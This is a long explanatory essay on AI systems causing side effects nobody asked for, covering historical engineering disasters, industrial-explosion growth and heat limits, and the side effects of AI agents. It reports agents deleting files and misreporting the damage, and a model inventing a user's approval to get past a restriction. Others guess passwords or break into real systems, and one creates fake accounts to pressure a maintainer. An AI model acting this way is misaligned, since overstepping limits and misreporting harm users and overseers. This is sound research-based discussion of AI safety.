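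People can work from incomplete instructions because they know much of what is left unsaid. Human contracts are usually incomplete and may have to be, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A contract for a dam doesn't say that the builder mustn't tip the rubble onto a school, because law and ordinary decency already rule that out. They propose research into AI that can fill gaps in its instructions from the same sources. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that an AI system, unlike a hired person, has no values of its own, but that an incomplete objective can still put it in conflict with its user. The claim that it has no values may be too simple, since training can also produce goals that nobody set. Either way, an AI system may lack the norms that people rely on to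 fill the gaps in a contract.

### Three human projects

People have caused this kind of damage without AI. Three cases suggest that better-written objectives would have prevented only some of it.

In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, and his colleagues looked for a replacement for the poisonous or flammable gases in refrigerators and chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1930 Midgley demonstrated their safety by inhaling one and blowing out a candle with it. His team had in effect worked from a list of forbidden harms, and CFCs caused none of the harms on it. CFCs are safe to breathe because they hardly react with anything, but this also means they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out only in 1974.

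For over forty years, nobody knew that CFCs damaged the ozone layer, so no list of harms written in 1928 could have included it. For the next decade the damage was suspected but disputed, until British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which led to a ban on CFCs. Two safeguards helped: atmospheric measurements by people outside the refrigerator business, and the ability to stop using CFCs. Slower growth in their use would have helped too, because less of the gas would have been in the air when the evidence arrived.

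In 1960, while a power company was filling the reservoir behind the new Vajont dam in the Italian Alps, about 700,000 cubic metres of rock slid into the water and a long crack opened in the mountainside above. The engineers realised that a far larger mass was moving, but they believed they could control it by raising and lowering the water level, and they kept filling the reservoir. On 9 October 1963, some 260 million cubic metres came down at once. The wave went over the dam and killed about 2,000 people in the valley below, but the dam stayed standing.

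Here the people in charge knew about the hazard but discounted it. Adding "no landslides" to the objective would have made little difference, because they already wanted to avoid them. The project needed somebody with no stake in finishing it who could order the company to drain the reservoir.

From about 1960 the Soviet Union greatly expanded irrigation from the two rivers that feed the Aral Sea, largely to grow cotton. The sea was then the fourth-largest lake in the world. The geographer Philip Micklin reported in *Science* in 1988 that by 1987 its level had dropped by nearly 13 metres and its area had shrunk by 40%. The fishing industry collapsed, and wind carried salt and farm chemicals from the exposed seabed over the surrounding towns and fields.

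This case closely resembles the river example, except that the planners had not forgotten the lake. According to Micklin, they expected it to shrink, which was the main harm, but thought this worthwhile because they had calculated that a cubic metre of water was worth far more on the fields than in the lake. However, they counted only the lake's tangible economic benefits, and most of them underestimated the dust and the change in the local climate, although a few scientists had warned of serious effects. A better forecast might have changed some minds about the dust, but saving the lake would have required giving the people who fished in it and lived beside it a real say in the decision.

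The Aral Sea also shows a limit to the omitted-variable argument, because an AI system that faithfully served the Soviet planners would have drained the sea too, perhaps faster. CFCs fit Russell's general point but not the competition for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The ozone damage was purely a by-product and contributed nothing to refrigeration, which is why replacing CFCs turned out to be fairly cheap.

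### Wouldn't a capable system know better?

Many people reply that a machine clever enough to re-engineer the oceans would surely know that its users want to breathe. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell quotes a version of this argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of our goals without understanding the problems it was causing us.

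Russell accepts that the machine may fully understand the problems its plan would cause, but he argues that they don't count in its objective, so knowing about them doesn't change which plan scores best. The robot in the vase example also correctly predicted that the vase would break.

This answer is correct for an agent with a fixed formula as its objective, but Brooks's point is stronger now than when he made it. Developers today mostly give instructions in ordinary language to models trained on human writing. Such a model would almost certainly say no if asked whether it may use up a quarter of the world's oxygen. Training can also reward a system for acting on the wishes it infers, so that its understanding affects its choices. Developers still have to test whether it acts on those wishes when a shortcut would finish the job sooner, because knowledge alone doesn't guarantee that it will.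 The engineers at Vajont, for example, knew that the mountain was moving but failed to prevent the disaster.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, proposes designing machines to satisfy human preferences that they don't fully know. Such a machine would treat instructions and other human behaviour as evidence about those preferences. If it isn't sure whether people care about oxygen, the machine has a reason to ask before using oxygen and to let people switch the machine off. Russell lists several unsolved problems, including how to combine the preferences of many people and what to do when those preferences change.

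The machine can ask about the oxygen only if it foresees the loss. Midgley's team could not have asked anyone about the ozone layer because it did not foresee the damage. The machine also has to ask the right people, since the Soviet planners would probably have accepted the loss of the Aral Sea.

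## How fast could AI-directed construction grow, and what would it do to the Earth?

The Aral Sea shrank over decades, and people used CFCs for decades before anyone suspected the damage. A builder that grows quickly leaves much less time to notice such harm. If AI systems and robots did all the work, construction could double every year or two by most estimates, while the world economy currently takes a few decades to double. Other researchers have estimated when industrial heat would make the Earth uninhabitable, with answers ranging from about thirty years to never.

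### Factories that build factories

A firm that doubles its machines today usually needs more people to run them, and new workers take about twenty years to grow up. If robots could do every job, factories could produce the workforce as well. Mines and smelters would supply metal, machine shops would turn it into machines and robots, and the robots would build more mines, smelters and machine shops. The network as a whole would copy itself, so no single robot would have to. Growth would compound, because twice as many factories could build twice as many new ones.

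In Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect this growth to happen in three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving each person advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. Together, these changes would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level, but only once. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and growth begins to compound. The third stage, by far the most speculative, is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything that physics allows. Small things can copy themselves faster, and Davidson and Hadshar use living creatures as a guide to the possible speed.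 Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

For the start of the second stage, the note estimates a doubling time of about a year, and it gets there in two ways.

One estimate of how fast AI-directed construction could grow compares the value factories produce each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using about $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that output had been new factories and machines, the capital stock would have doubled in about two years (5.4 / 2.6). Factories that run day and night under skilled AI management might double it in one year.

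The second approach is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, and twice as well, does $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But a growing robot population needs new factories, which cost more than space in existing ones, and building them quickly adds to the cost. This raises the estimate to between one and two years. Excluding the wages of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

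Both methods rely on a guess about how much AI would help to bring the answer down to a year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar call the work rough and put less weight on the second method.

They also expect growth to speed up, since industries usually get cheaper with practice. They guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, the first three would take three years, the next three eighteen months and the next three nine months. That makes nine doublings, or a 512-fold increase, in just over five years.

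### What the American economy could do if it only built

Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) starts from much more detailed data, an input-output table, which records what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

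Binder takes the 2017 tables for 398 American industries and adds what equipment each one owns and how fast it wears out. He then asks how fast the whole could grow if nobody consumed anything and all output went back into production. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find this maximum. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. Then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here Ax is the materials the industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and Bx is all the equipment they need to produce the output x. The rest of the output, gBx, is new equipment, where g is the growth rate. The maximum growth rate is the largest g at which every industry can still get its inputs.

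The growth rate, g, is easy to calculate for a single industry with invented figures. Suppose the industry needs $1.25 of equipment for each dollar of yearly output and spends 25 cents of that dollar on materials and replacements. The remaining 75 cents goes to expansion, so g = 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 / g, or a little under 1.2 years.

Binder adds the complications one at a time. These are his results for factories that run around the clock with realistic pauses for maintenance.

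| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Binder assumes that the average piece of a new structure waits six months before it becomes useful, a shorter delay than most builders would expect. He cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built in 168 days. If the wait were two years, as it could easily be for a large dam, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 before any of the other corrections. In Binder's tables, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, though he writes in a later article that such a rise would make no significant difference.

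At its maximum growth rate, this economy would be devoted mostly to mining, smelting and building. Construction would make up almost a fifth of output, compared with less than a twentieth today, and machinery would rise from 1% to 17%.

Metal shortages would barely slow growth. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne as they work through poorer ores, with a smaller increase for iron. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem. People have already extracted roughly half of what is recoverable, and building a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Ignoring construction delays, the maximum growth rate without fossil fuels falls from 0.79 to 0.45 with solar panels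 and batteries, or to 0.50 with nuclear power.

Today's economy can't start growing at these speeds, because it makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest transition to an economy that can, while keeping living standards at or above today's level. Energy supply is the slowest essential industry to expand. Under the most plausible assumptions, it first doubles in four to five years, and the next doubling takes about half as long.

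All of this assumes robots use the methods people use now. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets them choose other methods that already exist or once did, and gets doubling times of four to eight months. Some of the best methods when labour costs almost nothing are old. For example, a steel mill in 1947 employed more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery.

Side effects would be very hard to catch if construction doubled every year, because each year's building would equal everything built before it. A yearly inspector would find that half of all the factories were new, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of checking the world at regular intervals would need intervals of weeks. If CFC production had doubled every year, a ten-year delay in discovering the damage would have multiplied the amount of gas produced by about a thousand.

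### The heat limit

The energy people use turns into heat, whether in a motor, a furnace or a computer, and the Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space. *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* (Kümmel, 2024) traces this to the first two laws of thermodynamics, which no invention can violate.

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. The Sun delivers about 174,000 terawatts to the Earth, which reflects some 30% and absorbs about 122,000. The heat from human energy use is therefore about one part in 6,000 of the absorbed sunlight. Spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, it comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. The table shows what happens as energy use doubles, if none of the energy comes from the Sun.

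| Doublings | Energy use in terawatts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Watts per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 160 | 0.13% | 0.3 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 5,120 | 4% | 10 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 40 |

Estimates of present energy use vary, and *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts it at 23 terawatts. The difference between estimates is about a fifth of one doubling.

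After six doublings, the added heat is about two-thirds of the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. That extra heating is a little under 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' best estimate is that it would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C. If the climate responds to waste heat in the same way, six doublings would add roughly 2°C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. The oceans warm slowly, so much of this warming would come decades after the construction.

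Ten doublings might end life on the surface. A planet that gets too much heat can enter a *runaway greenhouse*, in which warmer air holds more water vapour, the vapour traps more heat, and the oceans eventually evaporate. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, report that some climate models reach this point with 10% more sunlight and others only above 21%. The waste heat from ten doublings would fall between these thresholds. Blocking the Sun would kill crops and help little, because even in total darkness waste heat would match today's sunlight after fewer than thirteen doublings. A civilisation that doubled every year would gain about three years.

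The amount of extra heat depends heavily on the energy source. Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise stay in atomic nuclei, so all of it becomes extra heat. That includes the heat a power station gives off directly, usually about twice its electrical output for fission, and the electricity itself once it is used. Coal and gas also add all their heat, along with carbon dioxide.

Because sunlight reaches the Earth anyway, solar panels add heat only to the extent that they absorb more of it than the ground beneath them did. Suppose a panel absorbs 90 of every 100 units of sunlight and turns 20 into electricity. Bright desert sand might have absorbed 65, so the panel adds 25 units of heat, while a fission station would add about 60 to produce the same electricity. On dark soil that already absorbed 85, the panel adds only 5. A very large solar industry would therefore have to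 choose sites carefully or make other surfaces paler to compensate.

Waste heat is easier to reverse than most side effects of this size. It stops when the machines stop, though the oceans would take much longer to cool. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, keeps trapping heat for centuries after emissions end.

### Thirty years, three hundred years or never

*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026), a discussion paper from the economics institute IZA, uses a method from the physicist Tom Murphy to estimate when the oceans would boil, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so warming the Earth from 15°C to 100°C would make it radiate (373 / 288)⁴, or 2.8 times, as much heat. That would take about 220,000 terawatts of waste heat, which is between thirteen and fourteen doublings from Naudé's starting point of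 18 terawatts.

At the historical 2.3% annual growth in energy use, this takes 414 years. Naudé then supposes that a superintelligence raises economic growth to 35% a year and that energy use grows nine-tenths as fast, at 31.5%. Energy use would then reach the limit in about 30 years. The paper's abstract gives 26 years, but that figure comes from dividing by 35% instead of 31.5% in the last step.

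Abbot and Malani use the same kind of heat limit and get anything from less than a century to never. Their model has no superintelligence in it. Output grows at its historical rate, and the question is how much of that growth comes from better technology and how much from more energy. Technology (A) improves at the rate

g_A = αL^λ / A^β

where L is the number of workers, α and λ set how much each worker contributes to new ideas, and β sets how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Small changes in β move the answer enormously. At 2.5, the middle of one set of estimates for different industries, the limit arrives in under 100 years. At 1.1 it takes nearly 200, at 1 more than a thousand, and at 0.9 it never comes. Simply continuing the historical rate of improvement gives about 300 years.

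The disagreement is mostly about how fast energy use will grow, and very little of it is about the Earth. Abbot and Malani's runaway greenhouse needs nine or ten doublings of energy use and Naudé's boiling point needs nearly fourteen, but the time each doubling takes matters far more. Energy use doubles about every 30 years at 2.3% growth and every 2.2 years at 31.5%, which explains nearly all of the gap between 300 years and 30. The answer "never" comes from assuming that an economy can keep growing without using more energy.

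Abbot and Malani's assumption is reasonable for the economy as a whole. A better medicine or film can be worth more without using more power, and Naudé gives little reason why growth led by a superintelligence should stay so closely tied to energy. The assumption is less reasonable for construction. Binder's economy grows by making more steel, concrete and machinery, and energy efficiency has improved by only about 1.2% a year since 1965. If industry were doubling every year, ten years of improvement at that pace would delay the heat limit by about two months.

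Naudé's date is still too simple. The formula gives the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle, not how long it would take to get there. At 220,000 terawatts, heating the oceans to boiling would take almost seventy years even if no heat escaped, though continued growth would shorten that. People would also die of heat long before the oceans boiled, as Naudé says, and an economy that still depended on them would shrink. Murphy produced the 400-year figure to show that growth in energy use can't continue indefinitely, according to UC San Diego's *Outer Limits Diminishing Resources*, and never meant it as a forecast.

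### Land, water, materials and air

Other damage would come well before the heat limit. If closely packed solar panels in sunny places average 40 watts per square metre, supplying 1,280 terawatts would take 32 million square kilometres, more than the area of Africa. Covering all of Earth's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, so a solar economy would run out of land soon after the eighth doubling. Nuclear power needs far less space, so it would let growth continue far enough for heat to become dangerous.

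If the growth ran on fossil fuels, it would damage the air even sooner. People now emit about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels and industry. If that doubled every year for six years, emissions over those six years would total about 4,800 billion tonnes, nearly twice everything people have emitted since 1850. Clean electricity would prevent only some of these emissions, because making cement releases carbon dioxide from limestone. That already adds about 1.6 billion tonnes a year, and six doublings would raise it to about 100 billion tonnes a year unless builders captured the gas or used a different material. Burning fuel also produces soot and nitrogen oxides, which harm people living nearby first.

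Binder finds that metals hardly slow growth, but mining them can still harm people who live nearby. Producing a tonne of copper requires processing roughly 200 tonnes of rock, so six doublings of today's copper output would mean processing nearly 300 billion tonnes of rock a year. A growth model includes the machinery needed to move this rock, but not the damage done by burying land under it.

Water is more of a local limit. Removing a gigawatt of heat entirely by evaporation takes about 36,000 cubic metres of water a day. Industry can use sea water or air for cooling instead, but this usually costs more, so the effect on a river depends on whether the builder has to pay for the water.

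Industry also concentrates its heat, so global averages are misleading. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* cites forecasts that heat released in cities could warm whole continents by 0.4 to 0.9°C by 2100, although the worldwide total is still negligible.

### The largest data centre today

AI infrastructure is tiny compared with these figures. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with 946 megawatts of computing equipment. That is about one part in 21,000 of humanity's energy use and one in 130 million of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Reaching 1,280 terawatts would take about 1.35 million data centres of this size.

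Locally, the site needs as much electricity as a large city, and it would use about 34,000 cubic metres of water a day if evaporation alone cooled its chips. The United States has more than 40% of the world's data centres, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), and their growing demand still relies heavily on natural gas. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each signed power contracts worth billions of dollars. Microsoft has explored nuclear power, and Google is backing geothermal. Both sources would cut carbon emissions, and at today's scale their waste heat makes no measurable difference to the climate.

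### Possible growth and likely growth

Binder calculates how fast an economy would grow if everything were already automated and its owners wanted growth. Grilo (2026), in a comment accompanying *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks this shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because we can't tell from the input-output tables whether robots will become good enough to repair a furnace, or whether the owners of the first automated factories will build more factories or something else.

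Some economists doubt that automation will ever be complete enough for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that when production needs many different tasks, the ones that machines do badly are "weak links" that hold back the rest. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could do the twentieth. His reply works for tasks that most people can learn, but less well for those that need a scarce skill or a fixed amount of time, such as waiting to see whether a new reservoir leaks. Even so, a twentyfold increase is more than four doublings, enough to do great damage to rivers and air without coming near the heat limit.

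People may also refuse to allow rapid construction. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* concludes that intense regulation could prevent a massive acceleration, although the incentives to build may make this unlikely. Binder is more pessimistic and expects that somebody will always allow the robots, because a state that bans them loses the factories to its neighbour and a country that bans them falls behind its rivals. But construction is easier to regulate than software, because a smelter or a power station takes up land, draws on a grid or a river, and is visible from space. Voters in many American towns have already turned data centres away. Regulation is harder when, as Binder describes, a government wants the factories for its own army.

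Industry could also leave the planet. Abbot and Malani point out that the heat limit wouldn't apply to a civilisation that had spread beyond the Earth, and that moving power generation or factories into space might be enough even if people stayed here. But the factories themselves would have to move. If satellites collected sunlight and beamed the power down, only the losses in generating it would stay in space. All the power people used on the ground would still end up as heat there.

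The move to space would also have to start early. If industry doubled every year, its heat output on Earth would rise from 4% to 17% of absorbed sunlight in two years, so the launch sites and first orbital factories would need to exist well before the heat became a serious problem. An agent whose objective doesn't include the climate has no reason to build them in advance, unless building in space happens to be cheaper.

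## Do today's AI systems cause damage nobody asked for?

AI agents do cause damage nobody asked for when they work with software, though some recent models do so much less often than their predecessors. Nearly all the evidence comes from software. It helps us judge whether AI systems tend to cause such damage, but it is of little use for judging how large the damage could be, because no AI system has yet run a construction project large enough to alter a river basin, let alone the climate.

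### Deleted and overwritten files

Millions of people let AI coding agents run commands on their computers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing this access between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

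In 158 of the reports, somebody had suffered harm, and in another 49 somebody had demonstrated an attack that would cause it. Of these 207 cases, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. The damage often spread beyond the folder the agent was working in, and some agents wiped entire drives.

In reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% caused losses that nobody could fully recover.

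These percentages describe the accidents people reported, so they don't measure how often accidents happen. Someone who loses a whole drive is more likely to post about it than someone who loses a paragraph, and nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Innocent requests with bad results

Jones and colleagues deliberately searched for accidents. They started with everyday tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. For each task, a language model proposed a plausible harm and reworded the request slightly to make that harm more likely. An agent then carried out the request. If the agent did no harm, the language model produced another wording, which still had to be realistic and innocent.

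In one case, an agent was asked to set up a remote-login account with limited privileges. It changed the settings for the whole machine to let everyone log in with a password, which made the machine easier to break into.

The researchers began with 361 reworded requests. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, the search eventually produced harm from up to 72.5% of those involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several programs. The rate in everyday use would be much lower. If only one wording in 500 is dangerous, the search may still find it, and the request would then count toward these figures even though 499 out of 500 users would have had no trouble.

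The search shows that dangerous wordings are common enough to find, and many of them also caused harm when the researchers tried them on other companies' models. A contract for a large dam contains thousands of instructions, so a dangerous wording has many chances to occur by accident.

### What the developers measure

AI companies can see far more of their models' behaviour than outsiders can. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, never did. The improvement was smaller in a broader test, which simulated over 54,000 coding tasks. Astra triggered about half as many warnings of more serious misbehaviour in that test as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model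 Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. In one of these cases, the model needed a user's approval to delete a job that was using computing power its own experiment needed. It made up a quotation from the user approving the deletion.

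Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that were blocked by a login screen, without giving them a password, and every model tried to guess one in 100% of runs. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the system in more serious ways. Some of Anthropic's training tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing, because they opened on a login screen without supplying a password and a model that guessed correctly could finish the task. Anthropic then checked all its training environments for computer use and found that about half either rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible. It removed these environments from future training runs until it could improve them.

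The first figure is an average over mostly routine work, while the second covers only tasks where the permitted route was blocked. The second is probably more worrying for construction, because large projects regularly run into obstacles such as a refused permit or a landowner who won't sell.

In a few cases, AI systems' unrequested actions have affected outsiders. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted.

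Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. All of these incidents happened in tests of hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are poor evidence of how often ordinary use causes damage.

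One reason to be careful with these test results is that models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, the newer Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. It isn't clear how much better or worse the model would have behaved if it hadn't.

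The second is that a model's rank depends on the test. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models through four safety tests and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement was expected, because the tests covered different risks, such as obeying harmful requests and following instructions hidden in web pages. Even so, a good score on one test is weak evidence that a model behaves safely in general.

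### Too much of a good thing

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models run to extremes, like the paperclip maker that never has enough paperclips, even when told that too much is bad. It ran two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, through a set of simple 100-step text games, ten times per game. At every step, the model received the current quantities and its latest reward, then chose how much to consume or harvest.

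Both models did well at keeping a single quantity near a target. With two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, they often let one grow out of control. This happened to the second quantity in one of GPT-4o mini's runs.

| Step | Units the model added | Amount above the target |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

The right choice at each of these steps was to add nothing. By the end, the quantity was about 110 times its target.

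In another game, which resembled the river example, the model divided ten units between two goods at each step, and each good became less valuable per unit as it accumulated. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but from the eleventh step it put everything into the first good. It finished with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. A hint in the instructions that balance was needed improved the results but did not prevent the failure.

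The rewards in these games counted both quantities, and the models lost reward by going to extremes, so a better-written objective would not have helped. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have started copying their own recent answers, or that they fall back on maximising when they are unsure. Copying would be a competence problem, which better models may not have.

The failures could also start late. In another run, GPT-4o mini was within four units of both targets at step 41 but finished 227 above one of them. A person who checked only the early steps would have seen nothing wrong.

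This small experiment tested two models from 2024, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected runs without overall failure rates. The experiment shows that a language model can behave like a runaway maximiser without having been built as one. Someone would have to repeat the games with current models to learn whether they also behave this way.

### Sharing a lake

In one of the games, a single model harvested food that grew back more slowly when less of it was left. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini often let the stock reach its maximum and then took too little.

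Sharing a resource makes the problem harder, because each agent keeps what it takes but all of them share the loss. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five AI agents fishing in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. The agents can therefore take 50 tonnes a month between them, or 10 each, indefinitely. If each takes 15 tonnes from a full lake, the remaining 25 grow to 50, and trying to take 15 each again would empty the lake.

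The agents could talk between catches. Even so, across this and two similar scenarios, the best of the 15 models kept the resource going for a full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication helped, and so did prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

More capable models do not necessarily cooperate more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested models in groups where each could contribute to a common fund that benefited everyone. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, cooperated less than some older models that don't. The result fits Critch's worry about automated firms, though a common fund differs from a fishery and o1 is now an old model.

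### Cooling a data centre

AI has also controlled physical equipment, with much better results. In 2016 the AI company DeepMind announced that its system had cut the energy used for cooling in a Google data centre by up to 40%. The system used neural networks trained on past sensor readings to predict how changes to the pumps, chillers and cooling towers would affect energy use. At first it only recommended changes, and operators decided whether to make them.

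By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly, as DeepMind and Google described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of different combinations of settings, and chose the one that would use the least energy without breaking the safety limits. The savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% months later.

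The AI discarded any action whose effects it couldn't predict confidently. It checked each remaining action against limits the operators had set, and the data centre's own control system checked the action again before carrying it out. Operators could take over at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary automatic rules. The engineers also confined the AI to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, giving up some of the possible savings for safety.

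The system was also safe because it could only change the settings of existing machines. It couldn't order another chiller or drill a well. The operators knew from experience which temperatures and pressures were dangerous, so they could write a nearly complete list of limits. Nobody has that kind of experience with a project that changes a region's rainfall.

An AI system that controls data centre cooling only to minimise energy may use more water unless somebody limits its water use, because cooling towers save electricity by evaporating water. Meta reported in 2024 that AI control of cooling in one of its pilot regions had cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%, so Meta was at least measuring both.

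DeepMind's project at Google is in the past, but its method has spread. In 2022 DeepMind reported energy savings of 9% and 13% from similar trials in two commercial buildings. Jim Gao, who worked on the original system at Google and DeepMind, co-founded Phaidra, which was selling AI control for data-centre cooling in 2025.

### From files to dams

Some of this damage should become rarer as AI systems become more capable. One of the agents in Zhong and colleagues' reports tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's entire home folder instead. A better programmer would have known that "~" is also shorthand for that folder.

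Better information also helps agents limit damage. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows an agent what each command has changed and lets the agent undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, they saw the changes but took them to be part of the job, and the file system held those changes back until the user had reviewed them.

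Like the robot in the vase example, some AI systems cause damage even when they know about it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model was aware it was doing wrong. The UK AI Security Institute found something similar when it replayed the incident with the software project. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

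Such failures can also become rarer. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, and GPT-6 Astra stayed within its target where GPT-5.6 Sol often had not. Greater capability alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Developers now also look for these failures and train against them, though they can do this only for kinds of damage they already know about.

Even a very low failure rate can matter in a large project. At one in 10,000, the upper end of Anthropic's figure, an agent that took a million steps to plan and build a dam would get around a restriction about 100 times. Most of these failures might be trivial, and other safeguards would catch some of them. Construction is also slower than computing, and more people watch it. But the number of failures grows with the amount of building, so a construction industry that doubled every year would have to halve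 its failure rate every year to keep the number of failures constant.

People also notice damaged files much sooner than damaged rivers. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm immediately, while damage to groundwater can take years to appear. Builders also have no equivalent of a file system that holds back changes until somebody approves them.

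## Can a system be penalised for changing the world?

A designer who can't list every kind of damage in advance can try penalising the agent for change in general. The agent then loses points for draining a lake or burying a forest, even if nobody mentioned either. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure change, and the best of them work well in very small simulated worlds. In larger simulated worlds, agents with such a penalty still did between a quarter and three quarters of the damage that agents without one did. None of these experiments involved construction.

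### The common form

Most of the proposals fit one formula, which Lindner and colleagues write more or less like this:

R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b_t)

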